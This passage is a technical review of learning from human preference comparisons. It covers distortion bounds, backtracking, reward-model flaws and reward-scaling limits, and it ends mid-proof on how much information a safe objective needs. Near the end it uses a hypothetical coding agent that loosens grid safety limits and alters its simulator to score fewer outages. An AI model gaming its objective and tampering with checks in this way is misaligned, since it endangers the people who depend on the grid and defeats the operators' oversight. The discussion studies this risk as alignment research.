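Nobody knows the value of m for a real language model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) come closest to a count in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They grouped the sentences in models' written reasoning by the internal activity that accompanied them. They tried up to 50 categories and settled on between 5 and 15 per model, roughly the point where further categories added little.

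Venhoff and colleagues' categories describe building blocks, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and a full response uses many of them in sequence. If each category counted as a strategy, the construction above would give a ratio of about 1.9 for 5 strategies and 2.7 for 15. If each sequence counted instead, ten steps drawn from 15 categories would allow about 577 billion strategies, whose square root is roughly 760,000. Most of those sequences would be useless or interchangeable. So m could be tiny or enormous, depending on what counts as a separate strategy.

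The assumption that post-training leaves the set of strategies fixed is also in dispute. Venhoff and colleagues tested it by steering base models, which had no reasoning training, towards particular kinds of step when a trained reasoning model would use them. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base models and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use strategies it already has, while imitation adds or alters strategies. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also supports this account of reinforcement learning. It reports 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning, all of which the original model could solve within 64 attempts.

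However, longer training on suitable tasks can produce new strategies. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on single steps of a symbol-rewriting game, so they could check every later move against the rules. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved only 17.5% of held-out problems and none of the hardest 32. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had begun to combine several steps into valid shortcuts, which it reused on other problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logic circuits.

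*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that these findings are compatible, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. If the model already produces complete solutions sometimes, training makes them more frequent. If it can perform only the separate steps, training may teach it to combine them, but only when it produces a complete solution often enough to be rewarded. In Qu's experiments, some small models that performed every step reliably still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution.

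When training creates new strategies, the theorem covers only part of the possible loss. It compares a policy with the best use of the strategies the model started with, and leaves out any that better feedback might have helped the model develop.

### Do comparisons suppress backtracking?

Zhao and colleagues propose backtracking, in which a model stops to check or redo an earlier step, as a real counterpart to strategy C. Backtracking slows the model on easy problems but lets it solve some difficult ones it would otherwise get wrong. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on ten problems, they found that the great majority of backtracks corrected no error. They infer that the model can't detect when backtracking is necessary and therefore backtracks almost everywhere.

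They also tampered with models' reasoning on 25 questions as the models wrote it. Inserting the word "not" every 100 tokens cut the accuracy of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from 40% to 28%, while a reasoning model of the same size stayed at 56%. Deleting a few characters at the same intervals lowered the ordinary model's accuracy to 24% and the reasoning model's to 48%. Reasoning models seem better at recovering from errors, but this test doesn't show that backtracking is the cause.

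The main experiment tested whether comparisons would discourage backtracking. Zhao and colleagues took 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer each question ten times. They discarded wrong answers, then paired a response that backtracked with one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro served as the annotator. It received either standard instructions modelled on OpenAI's, which discourage long or rambling answers, or a short prompt to choose the better solution.

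The original version compared the shortest direct response with the longest one with backtracking. A second version used the shortest response of each kind, and a third used a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, as the annotator. Each cell gives the share of choices for the direct response, then for backtracking.

| Version | Instructions | MATH | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 78% / 22% | 52% / 41% |
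| Original | Short | 94% / 6% | 70% / 30% |
| Shortest of each kind | Standard | 72% / 28% | 56% / 44% |
| Shortest of each kind | Short | 78% / 22% | 70% / 30% |
| Reasoning model as annotator | Standard | 72% / 28% | 74% / 19% |
| Reasoning model as annotator | Short | 78% / 22% | 78% / 19% |

The direct response was chosen more often in every row. The warning against rambling can't explain this, since the preference was usually stronger without it. But some margins are small. The LiveBench percentages match counts out of 27 but not out of 50, so probably only 27 questions produced a usable pair. In that case, the 52% to 41% margin is 14 choices to 11.

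A simulated annotator may also differ from a human one. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a pair of stories where all five AI judges preferred the reasoning model's version, but only two of seven human annotators did. The pair was chosen as an extreme case, so it doesn't show how often such splits occur.

Backtracking may not deserve a higher score. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after reaching a first candidate answer. More than 90% of their reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This would suggest that annotators who prefer the direct response are usually right, but the count leaves out corrections made before the first answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found 34% higher accuracy in cases where a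 model switched answers while reasoning. However, those models reason in internal states instead of text, and the cases with and without a switch may have differed in difficulty.

The biggest limitation is that both responses in every pair were correct. Backtracking helps when the direct attempt fails, and the experiment excluded those cases. Including them could change the result. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, backtracking solves all those the direct strategy solves and some others. Annotators prefer the direct response when both are correct, and a correct answer to a wrong one.

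| Solved directly | Solved with backtracking | Comparisons won: direct / backtracking | Strategy favoured | Loss in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | 40 / 50 | Backtracking | None |
| 60 | 90 | 60 / 30 | Direct | 1.5 times |
| 80 | 95 | 80 / 15 | Direct | 1.19 times |

As the direct strategy improves, the comparisons come to favour it over backtracking by a growing margin. The loss appears when the direct strategy passes half of backtracking's success rate, then shrinks because fewer problems remain that only backtracking would solve. The loss never reaches a factor of 2. The experiment could not have detected either trend, since a single model wrote all the responses.

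Comparisons also need not cover a model's reasoning. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to reason at length before answering everyday requests. Their reward model, trained on human preferences, scored only the final response. On chat benchmarks, these models scored 3 to 7 points higher than otherwise similar models trained without reasoning. The training format required them to reason, so the reward did not determine whether they reasoned or answered directly. Even so, in one family of models the reasoning grew longer during training, and the models began to list constraints and revise their plans.

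If annotators saw only the final answers, the 60 problems in the middle row of the table above that both strategies solve would be ties, and the 30 that only backtracking solves would decide the outcome. As a similar fix for annotators who do see the reasoning, Zhao and colleagues suggest declaring a tie unless one response is significantly better.

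## When inconsistent answers reveal how strongly people prefer

The bounds that grow with the number of options assume that people answer comparisons with perfect consistency. Real labelers sometimes pick the worse option. If they do so less often when the gap in value is large, their inconsistency carries cardinal information. Consider again the two readers with identical rankings of A, B and C. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 5, their choice frequencies still differ:

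| | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 (B = 0.9) | 62% | 98.9% |
| Reader 2 (B = 0.1) | 98.9% | 62% |

Gölz and colleagues note that with enough repeated answers from one person, the fitted scores recover that person's utilities up to a constant, and no loss remains. Developers rarely have such data. Each user may answer only one comparison, and developers don't know which users have similar tastes, so they see only the share of all users who chose each option in a pair.

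Even these shares can rule out the worst cases described earlier. In the example with 100 options and ten groups, a tenth of the users care intensely about a neglected option, and the others are indifferent but may all happen to rank it low. With Bradley-Terry noise, indifferent users choose at random, so their answers cancel out. At β = 5, the neglected option wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival, while the rivals tie with one another, so enough comparisons would identify it.

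### Why strong preferences count for too little

If a user's chance of choosing an option rose linearly with its utility lead over the other option, each user would shift the win rate in proportion to how strongly they preferred one of the two. The option with the higher average utility would then always win more than half the time, so a developer could identify it from the win rate alone.

The logistic curve flattens as the lead in utility grows. At β = 5, a lead of 0.1 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 62%, and a lead of 1 raises it to 99.3%. The second lead is ten times as large but moves the win rate only about four times as far. Suppose 20% of users value a at 1 and b at 0, while 80% value a at 0 and b at 0.1. The two options then win almost equally often, although a has an average utility of 0.20 and b only 0.08.

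Gölz and colleagues limit this effect with what they call a linearisation lemma, which encloses the curve between straight lines. At β = 5:

- A utility lead raises the win rate by at most 1.25 per unit, which is the slope of the curve at its steepest point, β/4.
- A utility deficit lowers the win rate by at least 0.493 per unit, which is the slope of a straight line between the points on the curve for deficits of 0 and 1.

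Averaging over users gives a rule that holds for any population and any two options x and y:

win rate of x over y ≤ 1/2 + 1.25 × (average utility of x) − 0.493 × (average utility of y)

If x wins at least half the time, y can be worth at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times as much as x. For any β, the ratio of the two slopes is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10. Gölz and colleagues prove that it is also the optimal distortion when there are many options and each user answers one comparison. The formula does not include m, the number of options. Instead of the unit-sum assumption, they need only that every utility lies between 0 and 1. If users choose a worthless option over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the optimal distortion is about 2.34.

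### Populations that look like coin tosses

To prove that no method can do better, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose comparisons reveal nothing. With β = 5 and 100 options, it could look like this:

1. A minority of 19.9% values one special option at 1 and everything else at 0.
2. The other 80.1% value the special option at 0 and each of the other 99 at 0.1.
3. The special option ties with every rival, because the two groups cancel out. Any two of the rivals also tie, since everyone values them equally.

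Each label is therefore equally likely to favour either option, and the labels would have the same distribution if a different option were the special one. The special option has an average utility of 0.199, which is 2.48 times the others' average of 0.080. Replacing 0.1 with ever smaller values, while adjusting the group sizes to keep the ties, raises this ratio up to 2.53.

The construction needs many options because a method can always guess. With two options, a random guess finds the special one half the time. If D is the optimal distortion for large m, guessing at random among m options gives a ratio of mD / (D + m − 1):

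| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | 2 options | 10 options | 100 options | Limit for large m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.43 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5.00 |

More options make the comparisons less adequate here, but most of the effect occurs while the number of options is still small. At β = 5, going from 2 options to 10 raises the ratio far more than going from 100 to a million.

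*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that the limit holds even if the developer picks each new pair based on all earlier answers. But a second answer from each user might help. In the population above, the minority would choose the special option nearly every time. If each user's answers are independent given their utilities, users would choose the special option in both of two comparisons with different rivals 31% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if everyone chose by coin toss.

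When each user gives several answers, Gölz and colleagues therefore prove the limit only for methods that rarely pick an option that would lose a majority vote against every other option. The proof still covers the usual methods, which treat each pair separately and ignore who gave which answers.

### Nash learning and standard reward modelling

Nash learning from human feedback attains the optimal distortion. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other permitted policy. A policy that always gives the same response may not achieve this. If response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the policy has to give each response a third of the time.

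The guarantee follows from applying the lemma once. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. At β = 5, the lemma then implies that the best policy's average utility is at most 2.53 times the Nash policy's. The argument works for any number of options, any KL limit and any choice of pairs, as long as every pair appears often enough for the developer to estimate its win rate.

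Standard reward modelling instead ranks responses by Borda score if data is unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves. At the best fit, each response's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Raising a response's score raises its predicted share, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

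Without a KL limit, the policy then moves to the response with the highest overall win rate. Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion of this choice is at most the square of the optimal distortion. Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that it is also at most twice the optimal distortion, which is the tighter bound when β is above about 3.8.

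| β | Nash learning | Standard reward modelling without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 10.00 |

The lower figures for reward modelling come from a case in which most comparisons involve one option, A. Option B narrowly beats A and gets the top score, although option C, which only ties with A, is worth several times as much as B.

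All these figures are worst cases that require strong disagreement. Brodkey and colleagues prove a better guarantee for populations that mostly agree. It depends on the shortfall, which is how much average utility users lose when they share the best single policy instead of each getting their favourite response. At β = 5, the average utility from Nash learning is below that of the best single policy by at most 1.53 times the shortfall. For example, if favourites are worth 0.90 on average and the best single policy 0.85, Nash learning achieves at least 0.77, whereas the general ratio would guarantee only 0.34. If everyone has the same favourite and the KL limit allows it, Nash learning does as well as the best single policy.

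Brodkey and colleagues also simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion under Nash learning averaged 1.28 for the worst-served group, and a method with group-specific policies lowered this to 1.08. These modest losses are encouraging, but because the comparisons were simulated, the experiment doesn't test how people's choices relate to their ratings.

### How near-copies change the scores

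A response's win rate depends on what it is compared with, so a standard reward model's scores depend on which responses developers choose to compare. Gölz and colleagues show how much harm this can do under a KL limit. In their example, β = 5 and 6.3% of users value response b at 1 and responses a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0.

| Response | Average utility | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c |
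|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.187 | – | 69% | 4.8% |
| b | 0.063 | 31% | – | 6.9% |
| c | 0.937 | 95.2% | 93.1% | – |

If labelers compare all three pairs equally often, a wins 37% of its comparisons and b wins 19%, so a rightly gets the higher score. If the pool instead contains 20 near-identical versions of c, almost every comparison of a or b is against one of those versions, and b does slightly better than a against them. The overall win rates become 7.9% for a and 8.1% for b, with b overtaking a at 19 copies.

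As long as the policy can choose c, the order of a and b doesn't matter. But suppose the original model writes a and b about equally often and almost never writes c. A KL limit of about 0.69 would let training eliminate either a or b, but not make c common enough to matter. Reward modelling would move almost all the probability to b, although a is worth three times as much.

The damage grows exponentially with β, which Gölz and colleagues express as a distortion of e^Ω(β). In their construction at β = 10, a is worth 220 times as much as b, and it takes about 3,100 copies of c to reverse the scores. Nash learning would lose at most a factor of 5.00 with the same comparisons. The labels therefore contain enough information to avoid most of this loss, but reward modelling doesn't use it.

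The example requires a pool of comparisons that differs greatly from what the original model writes. If developers sampled the pairs from that model, c would hardly ever appear. Gölz and colleagues don't know how large the distortion can be in that case, only that it can reach about β when β is large. They also show that reward modelling can have unlimited distortion at any β when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They worry about this in Chatbot Arena, which fits the same kind of scores and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

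A language model can express one answer in many ways, so near-copies are common. Developers can merge exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to detect. Halpern and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models write more fluent variants of the same answer. If so, a more capable model could make reward scores less reliable without offering users anything new.

The effect is stronger when labelers pick a favourite from a longer list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) illustrates this with guesses about someone's favourite pet. If half of people choose "dog" over "cat", adding "feline" should split the cat lovers and leave "dog" at half. The usual generalisation of the Bradley-Terry model to three options instead predicts a third for each.

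Xu and colleagues then trained reward models on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. When annotators chose between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model correctly learned that most of them preferred GPT-4's more informative style. When two more GPT-4 answers were added, it scored GPT-3.5's style higher because the GPT-4 answers split the vote. If 70% of annotators prefer GPT-4's style and spread their choices evenly across its three answers, each of those answers wins about 23% of the time, while the GPT-3.5 answer wins 30%. Xu and colleagues add that the flaw is not pronounced with ordinary pairs.

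### Rules that use only part of a ranking

Noise removes the growth with m only for methods that use enough of the information. Alipour and Goyal compare several voting rules when users submit full rankings whose pairs follow the Bradley-Terry curve. Their bounds for β = 10 are:

| Rule | What it uses | 400 options | 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Overall win rates | at most 10.0 | at most 10.0 |
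| Copeland | The majority winner of each pair | at most 10.0 | at most 10.0 |
| Plurality Veto | First choices and vetoes of low-ranked options | at least 10.0 | at least 15.4 |
| Plurality | First choices | at least about 199 | at least about 4,999 |

Plurality fails because similar options split the vote. Suppose there are 100 options, 2% of users want only W, and the other 98% would be equally happy with any of the remaining 99. Each of those 99 gets about 1% of first choices, so W wins with 2%. Any other option would have satisfied 49 times as many people. Picking a random user's first choice also does poorly. Its distortion approaches m as β grows, and it tends to miss an option that nearly everyone ranks a close second.

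Plurality Veto gives each option one token for each voter who ranks it first, then lets voters take turns removing a token from the option they like least among those left. Noise sometimes puts a good option last, and the vetoes penalise that option heavily. The rule's guaranteed loss grows with the logarithm of m.

Copeland's good result is more surprising because the rule ignores the size of each majority. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems also discard this information by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which makes the reward model rank responses as Copeland does. But noise in users' answers still affects which option wins the majority. Indifferent users' votes cancel out, so an option cannot win a majority if its rival is worth more than D times as much. The Copeland winner either beats the best option directly or beats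 a third option that does, and Alipour and Goyal show that in either case the best option is worth at most 2D times as much as the winner.

Randomising also helps. Alipour and Goyal prove that when β is large, any rule that always names a single winner based on win rates rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5β/8, a quarter more than Nash learning's β/2.

### Two accounts of the same choices

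Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on noise in this way. They argue that it is unclear when noise consistently tracks the strength of a preference, and they think noise is unlikely to be informative when labelers judge reasoning. Even if noise does track strength, a developer has to know the exact relationship in advance. Zhao and colleagues also prove that a different but natural relationship leaves the problem unsolved.

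In this alternative, which they call a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores, the chance of preferring an option is its utility divided by the sum of the two utilities. The comparison below uses an important request, with options worth 0.8 and 0.6, and a minor one, with options worth 0.008 and 0.006.

| Assumed relationship | Important request: better option wins | Minor request: better option wins |
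|---|---|---|
| Chance depends on the difference (β = 5) | 73% | 50.2% |
| Chance depends on the ratio (linear scores) | 57% | 57% |

With linear scores, choice frequencies reveal how many times better one option is within a request, but not how much the request matters. Zhao and colleagues use this gap to prove a loss of at least order m, where the options are now the strategies of a pretrained model. As in their noiseless theorem, queries must far outnumber both the strategies and the distinctions the model can draw. With 100 strategies, the argument runs as follows:

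1. Divide the queries into 100 groups with different best strategies, mixed so that the model can't separate them. In each group, the best strategy is worth 9,999 times as much as any other, so labelers prefer it 99.99% of the time.
2. A group whose best strategy is worth 1 produces the same labels as one whose best strategy is worth a millionth. The labels therefore cannot show which group has high stakes.
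3. The policy must give at least one group's best strategy a probability of 1% or less. If that group is the one with high stakes, the policy obtains about 1% of the achievable utility, a loss of roughly 99 times.

The noiseless theorem gave only order √m because it fixed the total utility for each query. Here the totals can vary, so the loss can be larger even though the labels contain more information.

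Gölz and colleagues proved a bound that does not depend on m. The result here does not contradict theirs, because the two rest on different assumptions about people. Under their assumption, a comparison with tiny stakes is always close to a coin toss, whereas with linear scores it can be as one-sided as a comparison with enormous stakes.

Comparisons alone can't show which assumption is right. A model with linear scores is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model whose score is the logarithm of utility. A reward model would fit the same scores to the same labels under either assumption, and only the meaning of the scores would differ. If A wins 73% of the time, it may be 0.2 better at β = 5, or 2.7 times as good on an unknown scale.

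Gölz and colleagues also assume that all users have the same β. Choice frequencies reveal only the product of β and the difference in utility, so a developer without other information can't tell a careful user from one with strong preferences.

### Does human inconsistency track strength?

Agreement between labelers is weak evidence of how strongly they prefer one answer to another, because disagreement can come from mistakes or from real differences in taste. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labelers could mean that they all had the same preferences and each made a mistake on 16% of pairs, or that nobody made mistakes and 16% of people wanted the opposite. In the first case, their inconsistency might reveal how strong their preferences are, but in the second, each person is consistent, so there is no inconsistency to learn from.

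*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a more direct test on HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset in which annotators mark which response they prefer and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 3. The test hides one annotator's judgment and measures whether stronger preferences among the others predict that this person will agree. Leaving the person out is essential because, when the analysis reused the annotations that had produced the overall label, agreement was 100% at every strength except a tie.

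The results suggest that stated strength carries relevant information. They don't show that the steps on the scale are equally far apart, or that strength can be converted into a reliable probability of agreement. The bound of Gölz and colleagues requires much more than agreement generally rising with strength, since linear scores would also produce that pattern within a single request.

Economists face a similar problem when they compare what people choose with how much they say each option is worth. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats both as noisy signs of an underlying preference. After accounting for an estimate of the average preference, it finds that choices look largely consistent with stable preferences. But estimating instability with its method requires choices and valuations from the same people, and assumptions about how noise and tastes vary.

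To decide between the two assumptions for language models, researchers would need to have the same labelers compare the same responses repeatedly, and to measure the value of those responses separately. They would also need to include requests with very different stakes, where the two assumptions lead to different predictions.

### Careful labelers and higher stakes

If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, more careful labelers raise β and weaken the signal about preference strength. With perfectly consistent labelers, the signal disappears and the noiseless bounds apply again. Combining labels by majority vote has a similar effect. At β = 5, one labeler picks an option whose utility is 0.1 higher about 62% of the time, while the majority of five labelers with the same utilities picks it about 72% of the time. Adding random errors afterwards would not restore the signal, because those errors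 would be just as common for large gaps as for small ones.

This does not justify preferring careless labelers, because the optimal distortion assumes unlimited data and noisy labels require more comparisons. Detecting a utility lead of 0.2 takes roughly 20 times as many comparisons at β = 1 as at β = 5. When users agree about what is best, reliable labels are better. The extra loss from a high β arises only when a policy has to trade one group's interests against another's.

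A model's new abilities can also raise β without any change in the labelers, because β is defined for values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a travel assistant learns to make bookings, and its best results become three times as valuable to users. If people's choices stay equally noisy for a given difference in value, β triples after rescaling. An initial β of 4.6 becomes 13.8, and the optimal distortion rises from 2.3 to 6.9. Fifty new writing styles that leave the range of values unchanged would not raise β.

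## How far a limited number of comparisons can guide a choice among many options

The limits described so far hold even if a developer can collect unlimited comparisons. In practice the number is fixed, and a model can write far more responses than anyone will compare. Of two theories from 2026 that address this problem, one bounds how much a given number of comparisons can improve a model's choices, and the other bounds how much information an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. Both start by assuming that the value of one option reveals nothing about the value of another. The values of real responses are related, and the conclusions change a good deal without the assumption.

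### The most that M comparisons can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, picture a pool of n possible responses (n rather than m, to keep it apart from M, the number of comparisons). The gold rewards are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. The developer picks M pairs in advance, without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and learns which response in each pair is better. The starting policy chooses a relevant response blindly, so it earns μ on average. Training may move the policy at most K away from it in KL divergence. The average gain over μ then obeys

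gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula combines two separate limits, and the smaller one applies.

The limit from K concerns optimisation alone, so it would hold even if every reward were known. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Raising the mean by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²) from the starting policy, so a policy with a divergence of at most K can raise it by at most σ√(2K).

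The limit from M comes from counting responses:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. A response that nobody has compared has an expected reward of μ, so choosing it gains nothing on average.
3. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt.
4. Even someone who knew the exact rewards of those responses could do no better than pick the highest. The highest of N independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

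The extra 1 inside the logarithm covers prompts for which no compared response is relevant and better than average.

Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. At p = 1, every response would suit every prompt, which is unrealistic because a packing list doesn't answer a question about tax. Lower values of p reduce the ceiling, as the table shows for a policy with no KL limit.

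| Comparisons (M) | p = 1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8σ | 2.3σ | 1.3σ |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 4.2σ | 3.6σ |
| 1 billion | 6.5σ | 5.8σ | 5.4σ |

At p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 1.4σ. Another 1.4σ would take about a billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the ceiling. The developer compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking of them. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant response that its KL budget allows. When K and p√M are both large, this method comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. Noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model don't change the result for large M, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

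With 300,000 comparisons, this method ranks only 774 responses, and the best of 774 is worth about 3.2σ. A developer who could choose each pair after seeing the earlier results would do better. With noiseless labels and p = 1, a knockout tournament of 300,000 comparisons finds the best of 300,001 responses, worth about 4.6σ. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report large savings in labels from a practical version. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model as the comparisons came in, and used an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the model did as well as one trained in the usual way on 200,000 labels, all collected in advance on the original model's responses. A larger reward model simulated the human labelers.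 Asghari and colleagues also project, by extrapolation, that a million labels would match a billion. Because returns diminish fast, even a large saving in labels can correspond to a modest gain in quality. Under the formula above with p = 1, ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling only from 4.6σ to 5.1σ.

### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold reward. This model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with 300 pairs per prompt and no response in more than one pair. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold reward at any N.

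As a check, they repeated the analysis with tilting, which reweights the 8,192 responses to imitate ideal training with a KL penalty. They also added Bradley-Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels. For each setting, they fitted several curves to ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. The table gives R², the share of the variation a curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

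| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth in proportion to M or √M clearly does not fit. The choice between √(log M) and log M is much less certain. For the smallest proxy the two are practically tied, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fits better by a statistically significant margin. The two curves are hard to tell apart in this range because, if they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. They differ more beyond it.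 From 300,000 to a billion comparisons, √(log M) predicts a further rise about as large as the one between 600 and 300,000, and log M predicts one about 1.3 times as large.

A good fit also doesn't confirm the reasoning behind the formula. In the theory, a response that nobody has compared has an average reward of μ, and none of the responses to the 128 test prompts had been compared. If rewards were independent, as the theory assumes, the proxies would have gained nothing on those prompts. Even on the training prompts, each response took part in only one comparison, and knowing that it beat one random rival raises its expected reward by only 0.56σ. The gains must therefore have come from generalisation, as the reward models learned which features of a text the gold model scored highly. The theory doesn't explain that process and represents it only by the number p.

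The number of prompts also changed with M. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The gold rewards were also not normally distributed. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions were skewed towards unusually bad responses. The experiment is good evidence that returns to additional comparisons diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact law.

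### A longer list of possible responses

The ceiling does not depend on the number of possible responses, n, so adding responses doesn't reduce what M comparisons can achieve. It does raise the highest reward available, which is roughly σ√(2 log n) above the average in a pool of n. The table compares the ceiling with this highest reward for 300,000 comparisons and p = 1. The comparison is an inference from the model, not one of its published results.

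| Possible responses (n) | Best available gain | Ceiling with 300,000 comparisons | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.3σ | 5.2σ | 98% |
| 1 trillion | 7.4σ | 5.2σ | 69% |
| 10²⁴ | 10.5σ | 5.2σ | 49% |

The relative shortfall grows with the number of options, but very slowly. Squaring the number of responses raises the best available gain by only about 41%. The first part of that gain also takes relatively few comparisons. With 10²⁴ possible responses, reaching half of the best gain takes at least 500,000 comparisons, while reaching 90% takes more than 10¹⁹.

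Other limits put most of this shortfall out of reach. Best-of-N with N = 8,192 has a KL divergence (K) of about 8, which caps the gain at 4σ even with a perfect reward model. At p = 1, the limit set by 300,000 comparisons would be tighter than the KL limit only when K passed 13.3, which corresponds to an N of about 1.6 million. At p = 0.001, it would be tighter once N passed about 1,600.

Under the same model, new abilities could also matter by making existing comparisons less relevant to users' requests. If a travel assistant learns to book hotels, its users will start sending requests for which the old itineraries are irrelevant, and p will fall for the existing data. With 300,000 comparisons, a fall in p from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the ceiling from 4.2σ to 3.6σ.

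### How many bits a safe objective needs

Aouad and colleagues assume in their model that an unexamined response is about as good as what the starting policy would have written. This may be far too optimistic for an agent that can change the world in ways nobody has seen. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume instead that most outcomes such an agent could bring about are much worse than the result of doing something simple.

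One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it does nothing or acts at random, the grid keeps running as before, because even writing a change that the operators will accept takes skill. Suppose instead that the agent is extremely capable and its objective rewards few outages and success in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent can therefore improve its score by loosening the limits and altering the simulator, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

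The options here are outcomes, meaning complete histories of what happens, and the objective scores outcomes rather than actions. The designer fixes this objective before the agent learns what its environment allows. Three quantities determine how much information the objective must contain:

- The threshold is the lowest average value that counts as safe. It is at most the value of the best simple behaviour, the kind that uses no knowledge of the environment or of the true objective.
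- The baseline is the average true value that results when the agent maximises an objective unrelated to the true one, plus half the standard deviation of that value.
- The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome.

If outcomes have independent values, and those values are unrelated to what is attainable, Marklund and colleagues prove that

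bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(threshold ‖ baseline)

The KL factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are the threshold t and the baseline b. It equals t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)), which is about 2.3 bits for a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01. With these values and an attainability of one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

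A simplified version of their proof shows where the multiplication comes from:

1. Each outcome is safe (worth 1) with a probability of 1% and otherwise worth 0. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and in any given environment the agent can attain only the outcomes in one group.
2. The designer writes the objective without knowing which group that will be. The agent then picks the outcome in the attainable group that the objective scores highest.
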